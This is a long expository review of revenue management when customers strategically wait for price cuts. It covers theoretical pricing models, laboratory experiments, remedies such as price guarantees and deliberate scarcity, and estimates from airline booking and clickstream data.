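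In Su's model, whether the seller should raise or lower prices over time depends on which customers are patient. If the customers who would pay most are the least patient, the seller should start high and cut the price later, because the others will wait. If the customers who would pay most are more patient, the price should rise over time. Airlines seem closer to this second pattern, but for a different reason, which is that their high-paying business travellers mostly start looking for tickets late.

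### How much revenue waiting costs

In the example, waiting cuts revenue by 28 per cent if the seller accounts for it and by 36 per cent if it doesn't. Published models mostly predict smaller losses. Li (2012), in *Empirical Studies Of Revenue Management Practices*, reports a loss of 7 per cent from Anderson and Wilson (2003), 20 per cent from Aviv and Pazgal (2008), and between 1 and 7 per cent from Levin and co-authors (2009), whose model includes competing sellers. The models differ in their customers, stocks and pricing rules, so the range shows how much the loss depends on the assumptions. The example produces a large loss because every customer is strategic, all are present from the start, and the product never runs out.

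A mixture of customers is more realistic. Suppose half of the 100 customers are strategic and half are myopic, with values spread evenly in both groups. The seller should raise its opening price from 62.50 to 66.67 dollars, rather than lower it to tempt the strategic half. It then sells early only to myopic customers and later offers everyone else a price of 41.67 dollars. This earns 2,500 dollars, 20 per cent less than if all were myopic. If it tried to sell early to both groups, it would earn at most about 2,380 dollars.

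Kremer, Mantin and Ovchinnikov (2017), in *Dynamic Pricing in the Presence of Myopic and Strategic Consumers*, analysed a similar market and found that this policy can remain the best until about 70 per cent of customers are strategic. Under it, few people pay the full price and most of the season's revenue comes from the sale, so a shop that sells nearly everything at a discount may be pricing sensibly.

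Gallego and colleagues also studied markets with both strategic and non-strategic customers. Their formulas imply that revenue falls by about 30 per cent as the strategic share rises from zero to 100 per cent, if stock is plentiful and values are exponentially distributed (many people would pay a little and a few would pay a lot). The decline is nearly linear, so each additional strategic customer reduces revenue by about the same amount.

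### How customers come to expect a sale

The equilibrium calculations assume that customers correctly predict the seller's future price. Real customers can hardly calculate the price that would maximise a shop's revenue. They more plausibly learn when to expect sales from what the shop did last year.

Gallego and colleagues describe a fashion item that a shop discounted three times in a 26-week season, by 20, 50 and then 70 per cent. Stores often hold their markdowns at the same time every year, so regular customers soon notice. European tour operators publish brochure prices about 18 months before departure, and customers know they can often save half or more by waiting. In US department stores, the average price paid fell from 94 per cent of the list price in 1967 to 80 per cent in 1997. Stores sold less than 20 per cent of fashion items at a discount in 1950, but more than 72 per cent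 by 1998. Both changes could have happened because customers learned to wait, or because stores raised their list prices to advertise larger discounts.

In Gallego and colleagues' repeated model, customers remember how easy it was to get the product in past sales. A simple version of their updating rule is

expected chance next season = α × (share of sale customers served this season) + (1 − α) × (expected chance this season),

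where α measures how quickly people learn. At zero they never change their minds, and at one they expect next season to be exactly like this one.

The two-period example shows the effect. Suppose the seller keeps its prices at 62.50 and 31.25 every season, α is one half, and customers at first expect no sale. The seller holds a sale in each of the first three seasons. From the fourth season on, it throws its unsold stock away instead.

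| Season | Sale held | Chance of a sale that customers expect | Early buyers | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0% | 37.5 | 3,125 |
| 2 | Yes | 50% | 16.7 | 2,344 |
| 3 | Yes | 75% | 0 | 1,719 |
| 4 | No | 88% | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | No | 44% | 20.7 | 1,292 |
| 6 | No | 22% | 30.9 | 1,929 |
| 7 | No | 11% | 34.5 | 2,156 |
| 8 | No | 5% | 36.1 | 2,254 |

Within any one season, a sale brings in money that the seller would otherwise lose. But after the first two sales every customer has learned to wait, and from the third season the seller earns 1,719 dollars a year. If it had never held a sale, it would have earned 2,344 dollars every year. It can get back to that level by ending the sales, but it earns nothing in the first season without one, because customers are still waiting. It takes until the tenth season for the seller's total revenue since the change to overtake what it would have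 earned by continuing the sales.

Customers' memories also make experiments misleading, because a result can be accurate for one season but wrong about the long run. A seller that tried a season without a sale would wrongly conclude that the policy earns nothing, and one that tried its first sale would wrongly conclude that sales are worth 781 dollars a season.

Whether a seller should destroy leftover stock depends on the sale price. Gallego and colleagues proved that when customers learn, destroying all leftovers is better for the seller than selling them all if the sale price is low enough, and worse if it is high enough. In between, the seller may do better to put only some of the leftovers on sale. In their simulation of a shop with 100 units and 25 seasons, the best limit on sale stock was about 30 units when customers learned quickly, and the shop had to vary the limit slightly from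 season to season. In the last season, the shop should sell everything because there are no later seasons for customers to learn about.

A shop that looks for the best limit by trial and error may never find it. In one simulation with customers who learned quickly, average revenue peaked near a limit of 25 units and again at 100. A shop that started at 70 and kept making small changes that raised its revenue would end at 100, the lower peak. The customers' learning also makes sales swing from season to season, and Gallego and colleagues warn that a seller could mistake these swings for natural variation in demand. They compare the likely result to spiral-down.

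Liu and van Ryzin (2011), in *Strategic Capacity Rationing when Customers Learn*, asked what a seller that understands all this and plans ahead should do. Store managers had told them that years of promotions had trained customers to buy on sale. The managers said they wanted to return to full prices but feared losing their customers. In the model, the seller chooses how much stock to order each season. Customers share an estimate of that stock, which is a weighted average of last season's actual stock and their previous estimate. If they expect plenty of stock, they wait for the markdown.

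Under the seller's best plan, the market settles in one of two states. Either the seller keeps stock short and some customers pay full price to be safe, or it serves everybody at the low price. The outcome depends on how much stock customers expect at the beginning. If they expect less than a critical amount, the seller can profitably keep them in doubt about getting a discount. If they expect more, changing their minds would cost too much in lost sales, and the seller does better to accept the low price. Two otherwise identical shops could therefore both be right to follow opposite policies permanently, because one held more sales in the past.

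The result depends on these customers disliking risk. If they cared only about the average outcome, a shortage severe enough to help would leave nothing to sell at the low price, so all sales would be at full price. Gallego and colleagues give an example of why it is doubtful that customers care only about the average. A theatregoer who would pay 100 dollars for an 80-dollar ticket does better, on average, by queuing for a half-price one if the chance of getting it is more than one in three. But a parent who has promised a child *The Lion King* probably won't take that chance.

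Learning produces the same outcome as rational expectations only if the seller is patient. Liu and van Ryzin found that as the seller comes to value future seasons almost as much as the present one, the state with short stock approaches the one that perfectly informed customers would produce. A less patient seller orders more stock than perfectly informed customers would lead it to order, and earns less in the long run. A manager whose bonus depends on this year's sales is therefore likely to run larger markdowns than the equilibrium theory predicts.

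### Experiments on waiting

Laboratory experiments can test whether people wait when waiting is the better choice, because the experimenter sets the product's value and knows which choice is right. In *Are Consumers Really Strategic?*, a 2010 working paper, Osadchiy and Bendoly let subjects buy at once or delay. According to Li, 38 per cent of them timed their purchases strategically, which was the rational behaviour. Zhang, Mantin and Wu (2018), in *Inventory Decisions in the Presence of Strategic Customers*, give the share as 77 per cent, citing a 2015 version of the work. The gap is so large that neither figure is a safe estimate of how many shoppers wait. Someone who sometimes waits for a good reason and sometimes buys on impulse could be counted as strategic or not, depending on how strict the test is.

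*Purchasing Scarce Products Under Dynamic Pricing* (2014) describes an experiment closer to a real sale, in which human buyers competed for limited stock over two stages while a computer set the prices. Total demand was close to what the theory predicts for fully strategic buyers. Individuals became more strategic with practice, but a minority kept buying myopically to the end. Kremer and colleagues report that in any given round, 17 to 41 per cent of buyers bought myopically and 6 to 13 per cent waited when they should have bought. Some of these mistakes cancel out, which may explain why total demand was closer to the theory than individual choices were. When the product was especially scarce, myopic buyers raised demand at high prices enough that the seller's best price was well above the theoretical one.

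The subjects in such experiments know there will be a second price and have little else to think about, so fewer people probably wait in ordinary life. *Are Consumers Strategic?* (2014) estimates from airline bookings that the share who wait is between 5 and 19 per cent on the middle half of the routes it covers.

Even people who think ahead don't weigh risk and delay as the cutoff formula assumes. In that formula, a fall in the chance of availability from 100 to 80 per cent matters as much as a fall from 10 to 8. Baucells and colleagues collect evidence from earlier experiments that the first fall matters more. When subjects were offered 9 euros for certain or an 80 per cent chance of 12, 58 per cent took the certain 9. When the chances were 10 and 8 per cent, only 22 per cent chose the 9 euros.

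Delays work in a similar way. In another experiment, 82 per cent of subjects preferred 100 Dutch guilders now to 110 in four weeks, but only 37 per cent preferred 100 in 26 weeks to 110 in 30 weeks. People were also more patient when more money was at stake. Asked to choose between a certain payment in a month and a 90 per cent chance of the same payment now, 43 per cent chose to wait when the payment was 5 euros, and 81 per cent when it was 100 euros.

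Buying now is certain and immediate, so these habits favour it. Baucells and colleagues built them into a model of a shop's markdown and ran an experiment to measure their strength. Subjects worked through lists of choices between buying at full price and waiting for a discount that they might miss. Before starting, each received a sealed envelope containing the one choice that would count for real money. When the model used the measured habits, the shop's best discount was 5 to 10 per cent larger than the standard formula recommends, and its revenue was 1 to 1.5 per cent higher. The gain is small, but Baucells and colleagues note that a typical retailer keeps only about 3 per cent of its revenue as profit.

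In other experiments, people play the seller. Zhang and colleagues asked subjects to order stock for a shop with computerised customers, some of them strategic. As the researchers' theory predicted, subjects ordered less when more of the customers were strategic, which left less stock for customers who waited. At times they ordered less than average demand even though the product was cheap to buy, a mistake that people rarely make in the same task without strategic customers.

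Kremer and colleagues had subjects set prices for 100 computerised customers with values from 1 to 100 dollars, in a market much like the example above. Each subject set an early price and a late price in each of 30 paid rounds. When all the customers were myopic, subjects started with prices that were too low but learned to set the best ones. When half the customers were strategic, subjects kept setting the early price too low. With 80 units to sell, the best early price was about 71 dollars, but subjects charged 63 on average in the second half of the experiment. They earned 1,184 dollars in the early season, more than the 1,020 from the best policy, but only about 1,570 in the late season, when the best policy would have earned 1,836.

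Kremer and colleagues suggest that these subjects stopped short of the best policy because it looks wrong. It requires a seller to let half its customers leave without buying at first and to make most of its money in the sale. The subjects had 30 tries at an unchanging market and saw the exact result of each one, whereas a shop gets perhaps two seasons a year and its customers are learning at the same time.

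## What sellers can do about waiting

An airline that cuts the fare when tickets sell slowly can fill more seats, but it teaches strategic customers to wait for the cut. In the two-period example, a seller that can change its price earns 625 dollars more than one that keeps its price constant when every customer is myopic, and 250 dollars less when every customer is strategic. The two sellers earn the same when half of the customers are strategic.

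Whether changing prices earns more than keeping them constant also depends on how patient customers are compared with the seller. If every customer is strategic and the seller values a later dollar at 80 cents, changing the price freely earns more when customers value a later dollar of benefit at less than about 55 cents.

### Announcing prices in advance

A seller can announce its whole price schedule at the start of the season. Filene's Basement, an American discount store, marked goods down automatically, starting at 25 per cent off and reaching 75 per cent after four weeks. Broadway theatres sell half-price tickets on the day of the show through TKTS booths. These sellers give up the chance to adjust the discount in response to sales.

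*Optimal Pricing of Seasonal Products in the Presence of Forward-Looking Consumers* (Aviv and Pazgal, 2008) compares a discount announced in advance with one the seller chooses later, when it knows how much stock is left. Liu and van Ryzin report that announcing the discount raised expected revenue by up to 8.32 per cent. According to *Contingent Preannounced Pricing Policies with Strategic Consumers* (Correa, Montoya and Thraves, 2016), announcing it worked better when the seller had plenty of stock, customers differed widely in what they would pay, the discount came at the end of the season, and the product lost its appeal at a moderate rate.

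The simplest schedule is a constant price. Chen and Farias, in *On the Efficacy of Static Prices for Revenue Management*, build on an older result that a constant price is close to the best policy for myopic customers when stock and demand are both large. A seller facing such customers changes its price mainly to correct for random variation in demand, which is proportionally smaller when demand is large. If 100 customers come on average, the actual number typically differs by about 10 per cent, but with 10,000 customers it differs by only about 1 per cent. Chen and Farias found that a constant price also loses little when customers time their purchases. Their result allows for customers who lose more by waiting the more they value the product, and a later version with Trichakis covers several products that share capacity, as connecting flights do.

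A wrong forecast doesn't average out in this way, however large the market. A constant price also leaves the seller with stock that it could have cleared. *Optimal pricing strategy*, by Wu, Ran and Zhu, weighs the cost of this leftover stock against the cost of offering a markdown.

Customers must also believe that the price will stay constant. In the two-period example, a seller that breaks its promise earns 3,000 dollars that season instead of 2,500. If customers never trust it again, it earns 2,250 in every later season. Keeping the promise therefore pays if the seller values a dollar earned next season at more than two-thirds of a dollar earned this season. Liu and van Ryzin make this argument in general form and note that it requires a seller with no known final season, since a shop about to close has no reason to keep its promise.

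### When the seller does not know demand

A seller that fixes its prices before it knows demand may fix the wrong ones. Suppose the seller in the two-period example has a new product that is equally likely to be a hit or a flop. If it is a hit, the 100 customers have values spread evenly from 0 to 150 dollars, and if it is a flop, from 0 to 50 dollars. All the customers are strategic and know whether the product is a hit or a flop. The seller finds out between the two periods, say from reviews.

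The best constant price earns 1,875 dollars on average, and no other fixed price schedule earns more. At 75 dollars, for instance, the seller has 50 buyers if the product is a hit and none if it is a flop. A seller free to change its price would start at 67.50 dollars, then cut to 56.25 for a hit or 25 for a flop, and would earn 2,188 dollars on average even though customers foresee the cuts.

Published results also favour flexible prices in some markets. Cachon and Swinney modelled a mixture of myopic customers, strategic customers and bargain hunters, and found that flexible pricing usually beat a fixed price path. Liu and van Ryzin point out that this is partly because the fixed policy in that comparison never included a markdown, so the seller couldn't clear leftover stock. According to Correa and colleagues, Cachon and Feldman found that flexible prices do better when demand is very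 uncertain or when visiting the shop is a burden for customers. Aflaki and colleagues found that fixing prices can also encourage more customers to think ahead.

But a seller can commit and still respond to demand by announcing a pricing rule. In the example, it could promise to start at 75 dollars, keep that price if the product is a hit, and cut it to 25 dollars if the product flops. That rule earns 2,375 dollars on average.

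Correa and colleagues studied rules in which the seller announces a first price and a menu of second prices, one for each number of units that might be left. The menu could list the prices that the seller would have chosen later, so the best menu is at least as good as flexible pricing. The best menu added only about 0.7 per cent to revenue compared with a fixed schedule when the seller had ten or more units and knew what kind of market it faced. When the product might succeed or fail and stock was small, the average gain was 4.7 per cent and the largest was 23 per cent.

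In one case, the seller gains by making the price drop depend on sales. The seller has two units and expects four customers on average, who are either all willing to pay about 1 dollar or all willing to pay about 2. The best menu starts at 1.53 dollars and drops to 0.99 only if neither unit has sold. The best fixed schedule drops to 0.99 regardless of sales, so it must start lower, at 1.46, to dissuade the 2-dollar customers from waiting.

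When a pricing rule depends on sales, customers can influence the price. If the seller in the hit-or-flop example judged the product by its early sales, the customers for a hit could all wait. The seller would conclude from the lack of sales that the product had flopped and cut the price to 25 dollars, and every customer would be glad to have waited. Correa and colleagues show that a menu can have more than one equilibrium when the seller has several units, although they found only one in the vast majority of their numerical cases.

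### Refunds and prices that only rise

Under a price guarantee, the seller refunds early buyers the difference if the price later falls. In the two-period example, anyone who values the product above the first price is then better off buying at once, whatever they expect the next price to be.

The guarantee also takes away the seller's reason to cut the price. After 50 customers have bought at 50 dollars, a cut to 25 would bring in 625 dollars from 25 more customers, but the seller would owe the first 50 customers 25 dollars each, or 1,250 dollars. Customers can therefore expect the price to hold as long as they trust the seller to pay refunds.

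With the hit-or-flop product, the seller can charge 75 dollars and offer the guarantee. If the product is a hit, refunds would make a price cut too expensive. If it flops, nobody has bought, so the seller owes no refunds and can cut the price to 25 dollars. The seller therefore earns as much as with the announced rule. Customers can't bring the price down by waiting together, because each prefers to buy early.

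| Policy, with strategic customers | Revenue if demand is known (dollars) | Average revenue for a hit or flop (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant price | 2,500 | 1,875 |
| Price chosen freely in each period | 2,250 | 2,188 |
| Announced rule that depends on demand | 2,500 | 2,375 |
| Price guarantee | 2,500 | 2,375 |

The guarantee costs the seller money when customers are myopic. With known demand, the seller still earns 2,500 dollars with the guarantee, but would earn 3,125 without it. The guarantee also works badly for an airline when a flight is nearly full, because selling the last ten seats cheaply would mean refunds for everyone already booked. If many customers forget to claim, refunds cost the seller less, and it is again tempted to cut the price.

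A seller can instead promise that its price will never fall. In the two-period example, a seller who does this earns no more than it would with a constant price, even for the hit-or-flop product. All the customers are there from the start, so those who would pay a higher price later have already bought.

The freedom to raise prices is worth more to an airline, because many of its high-paying customers start looking late. An airline that promises not to make last-minute cuts can still raise the fare on flights that fill quickly, but some slower flights will leave with seats that a cut would have filled. Regular customers can check the promise against the fares they see, and a single cut would break it. The value of the promise depends on how many passengers would otherwise wait, which researchers have tried to estimate from bookings.

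### Stocking too little on purpose

A seller can also make waiting riskier. The Spanish clothing chain Zara sometimes stops making an item that is still selling well, so that customers learn to buy what they like when they first see it. Analysts estimate that less than 10 per cent of its stock goes unsold, compared with an industry average of almost 20 per cent.

In Liu and van Ryzin's 2008 model, the seller commits to a high price followed by a low one, then chooses how much to stock. The customers dislike risk. Suppose there are again 100 of them, who value the product at between 0 and 100 dollars, and that the prices are 60 and 40 dollars. The product costs the seller nothing, and neither side minds delay. Customers' satisfaction from a gain is proportional to its square root, so they value a certain gain of 25 dollars as much as an even chance of gaining 100.

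The seller should then stock about 46 units. About 37 customers buy early at 60 dollars, leaving 9 units for the 23 people who want one at 40. A customer who values the product at 63 dollars is only just willing to pay 60, because waiting offers only a 38 per cent chance of buying at 40. The seller earns about 2,553 dollars, compared with 2,500 from a constant price of 50. If it could also choose the best pair of prices, about 52 and 37 dollars, it would earn about 2,612. So even with customers who dislike risk this much, scarcity adds less than 5 per cent to revenue.

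Competition can wipe out the gain from deliberate scarcity. Customers judge their chance of finding the product across all the shops that sell it, but each shop bears the full cost of the sales it turns away. Liu and van Ryzin calculate how many competing sellers make deliberate scarcity unsustainable. In the example with prices of 60 and 40 dollars, one identical rival is enough, and the two sellers then stock enough to serve everybody at 40 dollars.

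The right amount of scarcity is also hard to set. In one of Liu and van Ryzin's cases, a 40 per cent error in the discount price cost the seller 5 per cent of its profit, while an error of the same size in the stock level cost up to 25 per cent. In another of their examples, the same stock and prices can lead to two outcomes, depending on what customers expect. They buy early and cause a shortage if they expect one, but if they expect plenty, most wait, and 72 per cent of those who wait get the product.

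Customers can believe in a shortage if the seller has ordered little stock and can't get more before the season ends. An airline has more trouble convincing them because its seats exist whether it offers them or not. If it holds some back to create a shortage, it will want to release them just before departure.

A seller can also keep customers unsure of when the discount will come. Dilmé and Garrett (2025), in *A Dynamic Theory of Random Price Discounts*, find that when the seller can commit to a pricing policy and buyers dislike risk, the best policy is a constant high price with occasional series of discounts at random times. Bansal and Maglaras (2008), in *Dynamic pricing when customers strategically time their purchase*, find that two price levels are nearly optimal when buyers are only slightly averse to risk.

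### Hiding the brand

Airlines and hotels can sell their last seats and rooms through websites that don't reveal the company's name until the customer has paid. This is called opaque selling. *Revenue Management with Strategic Customers* (Jerath, Netessine and Veeraraghavan, 2010) analyses it alongside ordinary last-minute sales.

Suppose a traveller values a flight on her preferred airline at 100 dollars and one on its rival at 40. The ordinary fare is 80. If her airline always sold its leftover seats openly for 55, she would wait, since she would gain 45 dollars instead of 20. If the 55-dollar ticket were equally likely to be for either airline, it would be worth only 70 to her on average. Waiting would then gain her 15 instead of 20, so she would buy now. Another traveller, who values either flight at 60, would take the 55-dollar ticket.

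This remedy requires no promise from the airline, which can still clear its seats. The airline gives up the higher price that some last-minute customers would pay for a named flight, and it also pays the website's commission. If the first traveller valued both airlines at 100 dollars, hiding the name would not affect her choice and she would wait. The method also fails if customers can guess the name, for example because only one airline still has empty seats.

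### The best possible selling rule

In *Revenue Management with Forward-Looking Buyers*, Board and Skrzypacz (2016) asked which method of selling a limited stock by a deadline earns the most, without assuming that the seller posts prices. In their model, buyers arrive at random, can wait, and lose something by waiting. The seller knows the distribution of buyers' values but not any individual buyer's value, and can commit to a method.

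"Revenue Management with Forward-Looking Buyers" (Board and Skrzypacz, 2016) finds that the seller should set a cutoff and sell a unit to the buyer with the highest value as soon as that value exceeds it. The cutoff depends only on how many units and how much time are left, and not on who else is waiting, because selling to the highest-value buyer now or later doesn't change the order in which the others are served. The seller therefore doesn't need to ask buyers for their values. If it can change its price continuously, it can get the same result with posted prices and an auction at the deadline for the last unit, if that is still unsold.

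With one unit and a steady flow of buyers, the cutoff x before the deadline satisfies

r × m(x) = λ × E[max{m(v) − m(x), 0}],

where r is the discount rate, λ is the rate at which buyers arrive and v is the value of a new buyer. The function m(v) is the revenue from selling to a buyer with value v, after subtracting what the seller loses because buyers with higher values can no longer be charged as much. The left side is the cost of waiting a moment longer, and the right side is the expected gain from the arrival of a better buyer.

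Suppose the unit is a ticket, ten buyers arrive over the season on average, their values are spread evenly from 0 to 100 dollars, and a season's delay reduces payoffs by about 10 per cent. The cutoff is about 91 dollars throughout the season. The seller charges a price that leaves a buyer with that value indifferent between buying and waiting. The price must be below 91, because this buyer would gain nothing by paying 91. It starts at about 87 dollars and gradually falls to 81. If nobody has bought by the deadline, the seller holds an auction with a minimum price of 50.

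With several units, the price drifts down between sales and jumps up after each one. The seller responds to its sales throughout, but by a rule it fixed at the start. Board and Skrzypacz find that profits are higher than with myopic buyers, whereas waiting reduced revenue in the earlier examples. The difference arises because the myopic buyers in their comparison leave for good if they don't buy at once, while buyers who wait can still buy later.

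Board and Skrzypacz think commitment is realistic for sellers that automate their pricing and use the same system repeatedly. For other sellers, they regard the result as an upper limit on what is possible. The simple cutoffs also depend on buyers staying until the end. If some might lose interest and leave, the seller needs to know who is still waiting, and posted prices are no longer enough. A seller that is still learning what people will pay would also have to commit before it knows which rule is best.

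In Choi and colleagues' model of a single ticket, the announced price never rises. Each buyer chooses a target time that depends on their value, and buys on arrival if that time has already passed. They choose the time t that maximises

(v − p(t)) × e^(−λt(1 − x(t))),

where p(t) is the price at time t and x(t) is the lowest value at which a buyer would have bought by then, with values running from 0 to 1. The second factor is the chance that the ticket is still available.

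In Choi and colleagues' simulations, a patient seller did best by keeping the price high and dropping it sharply at the end, which has much the same effect as an auction. A less patient seller did better with a constant price, and a very impatient one with a steady decline. A patient seller's loss from using a constant price depends on the number of buyers. If buyers' values run up to 100 dollars and 20 buyers come on average, Choi and colleagues' formula gives a best constant price of about 86 dollars, which earns 81 dollars on average, while an ideal auction at the deadline would earn 90. With only one buyer on average, the best constant price earns about 20 dollars and the auction about 21.

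Sellers that can't commit to anything also benefit from a deadline. *Managing Strategic Buyers* (2009) finds that, in equilibrium, such a seller with one unit and only a few buyers asks for more than anyone will pay until the very end, then drops to a price still above its cost. With many buyers, it lowers the price continuously until the keenest buyer takes the unit.

When stock is short, competition between customers gives them some reason not to wait, as a promise about future prices would. Correa and colleagues cite a comparison by Dasu and Tong, in which announced prices did better when stock exceeded demand, but neither policy was consistently better when stock fell short. An airline therefore probably has more to gain from a believable promise on its half-empty flights than on its full ones, although the half-empty flights are also where it will most want to cut the fare.

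## What airline data show about waiting

Bookings alone can't show how many travellers would wait for a late fare cut. A passenger who bought three weeks before departure may have waited a month hoping for a lower fare, or may have decided to take the trip only on the morning of the booking.

Some researchers have looked for purchases that move from one week to the next when fares are about to fall. This method produced the estimate that between 5 and 19 per cent of travellers are strategic on the middle half of routes. Others have followed people's searches on an airline's website and estimated that about 2 per cent may have waited and found a lower fare.

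### Fares joined to bookings

The higher estimate comes from *Are Consumers Strategic?* (2014), by Jun Li, Nelson Granados and Serguei Netessine. An earlier version is a chapter of Li's 2012 dissertation, which sets out the method in full. The researchers collected the lowest fares on four travel websites for trips in spring 2005, and matched 4.5 million fares to 5.9 million bookings from the reservation systems that travel agents use. The data cover 111 city pairs and 45 departure dates, with three months of bookings before each date.

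Travellers had some reason to wait for a lower fare. From one week to the next, the average lowest fare for a trip rose 51 per cent of the time and fell 40 per cent of the time. Until about three weeks before departure, a fall was about as likely as a rise, but fares rose 96 per cent of the time going into the final week.

In the model, myopic customers either buy in the week they start looking or leave for good. Strategic customers wait for one week if they expect the fare to fall, then decide whether to buy. Sales in week t are

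(1 − θ) q(pₜ, t) + θ(1 − zₜ) q(pₜ, t) + θzₜ₋₁ q(pₜ, t − 1),

where θ is the strategic share and q(p, t) is the number of customers starting to look in week t who would buy at a fare of p. The term zₜ is 1 if strategic customers wait in week t and 0 if they don't.

Suppose that 50 of each week's new customers would buy at 250 dollars and 60 would buy at 200. The fare is 250 this week, 200 next week and higher after that. If everyone is myopic, the airline sells 50 tickets and then 60. If a fifth of customers are strategic and expect the lower fare, ten of the first 50 wait and the airline sells only 40 tickets. The next week it sells 72, 60 to new customers and 12 to people who waited, including two who would not have paid 250. Weeks in which fares keep rising show how customers respond to price alone, because nobody then has a reason to wait. The researchers attribute the additional drop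 in sales before a fare cut, and the additional rise after it, to strategic customers.

Airlines cut fares on flights that sell badly, so the dip in sales before a cut would often appear even if nobody waited for it. The model allows for this by giving each departure date its own level of demand and letting weak demand in one week carry over into the next. This correction is sensible but may not capture everything the airline knew when it cut the fare. The surge could also include travellers who never planned to wait, such as someone who found 250 dollars too much and happened to look again a week later. The model does not include such customers and could count some of them as strategic.

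Li's dissertation estimated that the average share of strategic customers across routes was 24 per cent if all customers were equally sensitive to price, and 17 per cent if strategic customers' price sensitivity could differ from that of other customers. Under either assumption, the estimated share was statistically distinguishable from zero on only about half of the 111 routes. The published article found more strategic customers on shorter trips where travellers had attractive alternatives to flying. Most strategic customers started looking for tickets either very early or close to departure.

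### How much foresight to assume

To estimate the strategic share, the researchers had to know when strategic customers expected a fall, and nobody had recorded what they expected. Li therefore tried three assumptions about their foresight. The results for one leisure route, with flights to Orlando, were:

| What strategic customers know | Estimated share (per cent) | 95 per cent confidence interval |
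|---|---|---|
| Next week's fare | 5.2 | 0.1–12.2 |
| The odds of a fall, given how the airline sets fares | 29.2 | 15.1–54.1 |
| The odds of a fall, judged from past fares | 38.5 | 19.8–39.4 |

The estimate rises because people who can only judge the odds of a price fall will miss many of them. If one in four strategic customers anticipates a given fall, and five of every hundred customers delay their purchase, then 20 of the hundred are strategic.

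The sales data hardly help to choose between these assumptions, because the three versions of the model explained similar shares of the variation in sales on this route (39, 41 and 42 per cent). Li considers the second and third more realistic, since no traveller knows next week's fare. An airline loses money only when people actually delay a purchase, so even a large strategic share may do little harm if most of those customers guess wrong. The harm could grow if forecasting tools improved their guesses.

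### If everyone waited, or fares never fell

Li's dissertation also simulates what would happen if every customer became strategic. The simulated customers wait for a week at most, and the airline keeps its existing pricing rule. On nine routes in ten, the change in revenue is between −2.7 and +1.0 per cent if customers know the next fare, and between −1.0 and +0.8 per cent if they know only the odds. These effects are far smaller than the losses of up to 20 per cent in the theoretical models.

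On the Orlando route, revenue rose by between 0.2 and 1.4 per cent. In this model, a myopic customer who finds the fare too high never returns, but a strategic one gets a second chance to buy. Board and Skrzypacz found higher profits with patient buyers for a similar reason. On a business route to Atlanta, where more customers would have paid the higher fare anyway, revenue fell by between 0.4 and 1.0 per cent.

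In another simulation, the airline kept its usual pricing rule but left the fare unchanged whenever the rule would have cut it. Revenue rose by about 3 per cent on the median route. When customers knew only the odds, it rose by 3.6 per cent on the Atlanta route but fell by 2.4 per cent on the Orlando route. The published article likewise concludes that a promise never to cut fares is more likely to help on business routes and could hurt on leisure routes.

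Nearly all of the 3.6 per cent gain must have come from charging more rather than from stopping people from waiting. In the dissertation's simulation, the airline earned 55,590 dollars from an average departure date on the Atlanta route with its existing customers, and would have earned 55,601 with no strategic customers at all, so waiting cost it almost nothing. The average fare paid rose by 6 per cent, while the number of passengers fell by only 3 per cent.

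Either the airlines on this route were charging too little, or the model understates how many passengers a higher fare would drive away. The second explanation is plausible, because in a closely related version, non-strategic customers' estimated response to price was statistically indistinguishable from zero. But there is also evidence from inside an airline that its pricing program tends to set fares too low.

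### Forecasts set too high on purpose

Hortaçsu and colleagues (2024) studied a large US airline whose pricing program does not account for its own later price changes or the airline's other flights. Both omissions tend to make the program undervalue a seat held back for later.

If a flight has plenty of seats, the program offers the lowest fare on the menu, even when a higher one would earn more. By the airline's own demand estimates, the lowest fare was too low in 98 per cent of cases.

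The analysts who forecast demand don't control the menu of fares, but they can raise the forecast. An analyst who expects 60 more bookings might enter 69. The program then holds back more seats for later customers, and the fare goes up. Hortaçsu and colleagues found an average upward bias of 15 per cent in the forecasts. It fell from nearly 25 per cent early in the booking period to 8 per cent close to departure. Even with the inflated forecasts, 38 per cent of flights had fares that were too low by the airline's own estimates.

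In the simulations, the forecasting department could not profitably change its adjustments to these forecasts while the fare menu stayed the same, and the pricing department could not gain by removing the low fares on its own. An outsider who checked the forecasts against sales would probably recommend removing the bias, but as with spiral-down, a more accurate forecast need not lead to better prices.

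The inflated forecasts also affect how much travellers can gain by waiting. Hortaçsu and colleagues found that the airline's methods raise early fares above the optimal level. With optimal prices, the airline would earn about 14 per cent more, and customers would have even less reason to wait because early fares would be lower and late fares higher.

### Searches on an airline's website

The same airline gave Hortaçsu and colleagues two years of clickstream data, a record of everything visitors did on its website. The researchers linked searches across devices and browser cookies to see whether shoppers came back. Ninety per cent of customers finished searching within a day, and a fifth of the rest later saw a lower fare on at least one flight. These are the 2 per cent who may have waited and obtained a lower price. The researchers contrast this figure with the estimate of 5 to 19 per cent,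 and use it to justify a model in which nobody waits.

The two estimates measure different things. The 2 per cent excludes customers who waited and then found a higher fare, although they are just as strategic as those who found a lower one. The 10 per cent who kept searching are a better match for the strategic share in *Are Consumers Strategic?*, and 10 per cent is within the published range. Some of them probably came back for other reasons, though, such as having to ask a manager or spouse before booking.

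Some waiting also does not show up in an airline's website data. A traveller can watch fares on a comparison site for a month and visit the airline's site once, to buy. Somebody who knows that an airline holds a sale every January may not look until then. The 10 per cent could therefore be too high or too low.

Marsh, Scott and colleagues (2024), in *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, studied 12 million searches on a North American airline's website between November 2022 and April 2023. More than 10 per cent of loyalty scheme members who searched without booking later searched the same route again. Some may have been planning a different trip. The researchers could link a person's visits only if that person logged in, and 60 per cent of searches came from people who hadn't. Marsh and colleagues suspect that many loyalty members compare fares without logging in until they are ready to buy. If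 so, the records would often miss the earlier visits of someone who waited.

### Fares that double in sixty days

In *The Welfare Effects of Dynamic Pricing*, Williams (2021) tracked more than 12,000 flights over the sixty days before departure, mostly on US routes where only one airline flew nonstop. The average fare rose from about 200 dollars to nearly 400. Well before departure, fare cuts were about as common as increases, and fares tended to rise after a day with bookings and to stay the same or fall after a day without. Close to departure, fares rose whether or not tickets were selling. Fares rose by an average of 3.43 dollars a day over the whole period, so a traveller who waited through a week chosen at random would have paid about 24 dollars more on average.

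Williams compared fares that change over time with a single constant fare for each flight. He attributed two-thirds of the extra revenue from changing fares to charging late customers more, and one-third to adjusting fares when sales are unexpectedly strong or weak. Even an airline whose customers were all myopic would therefore raise its fares towards departure, and this increase also removes most of the reason to wait.

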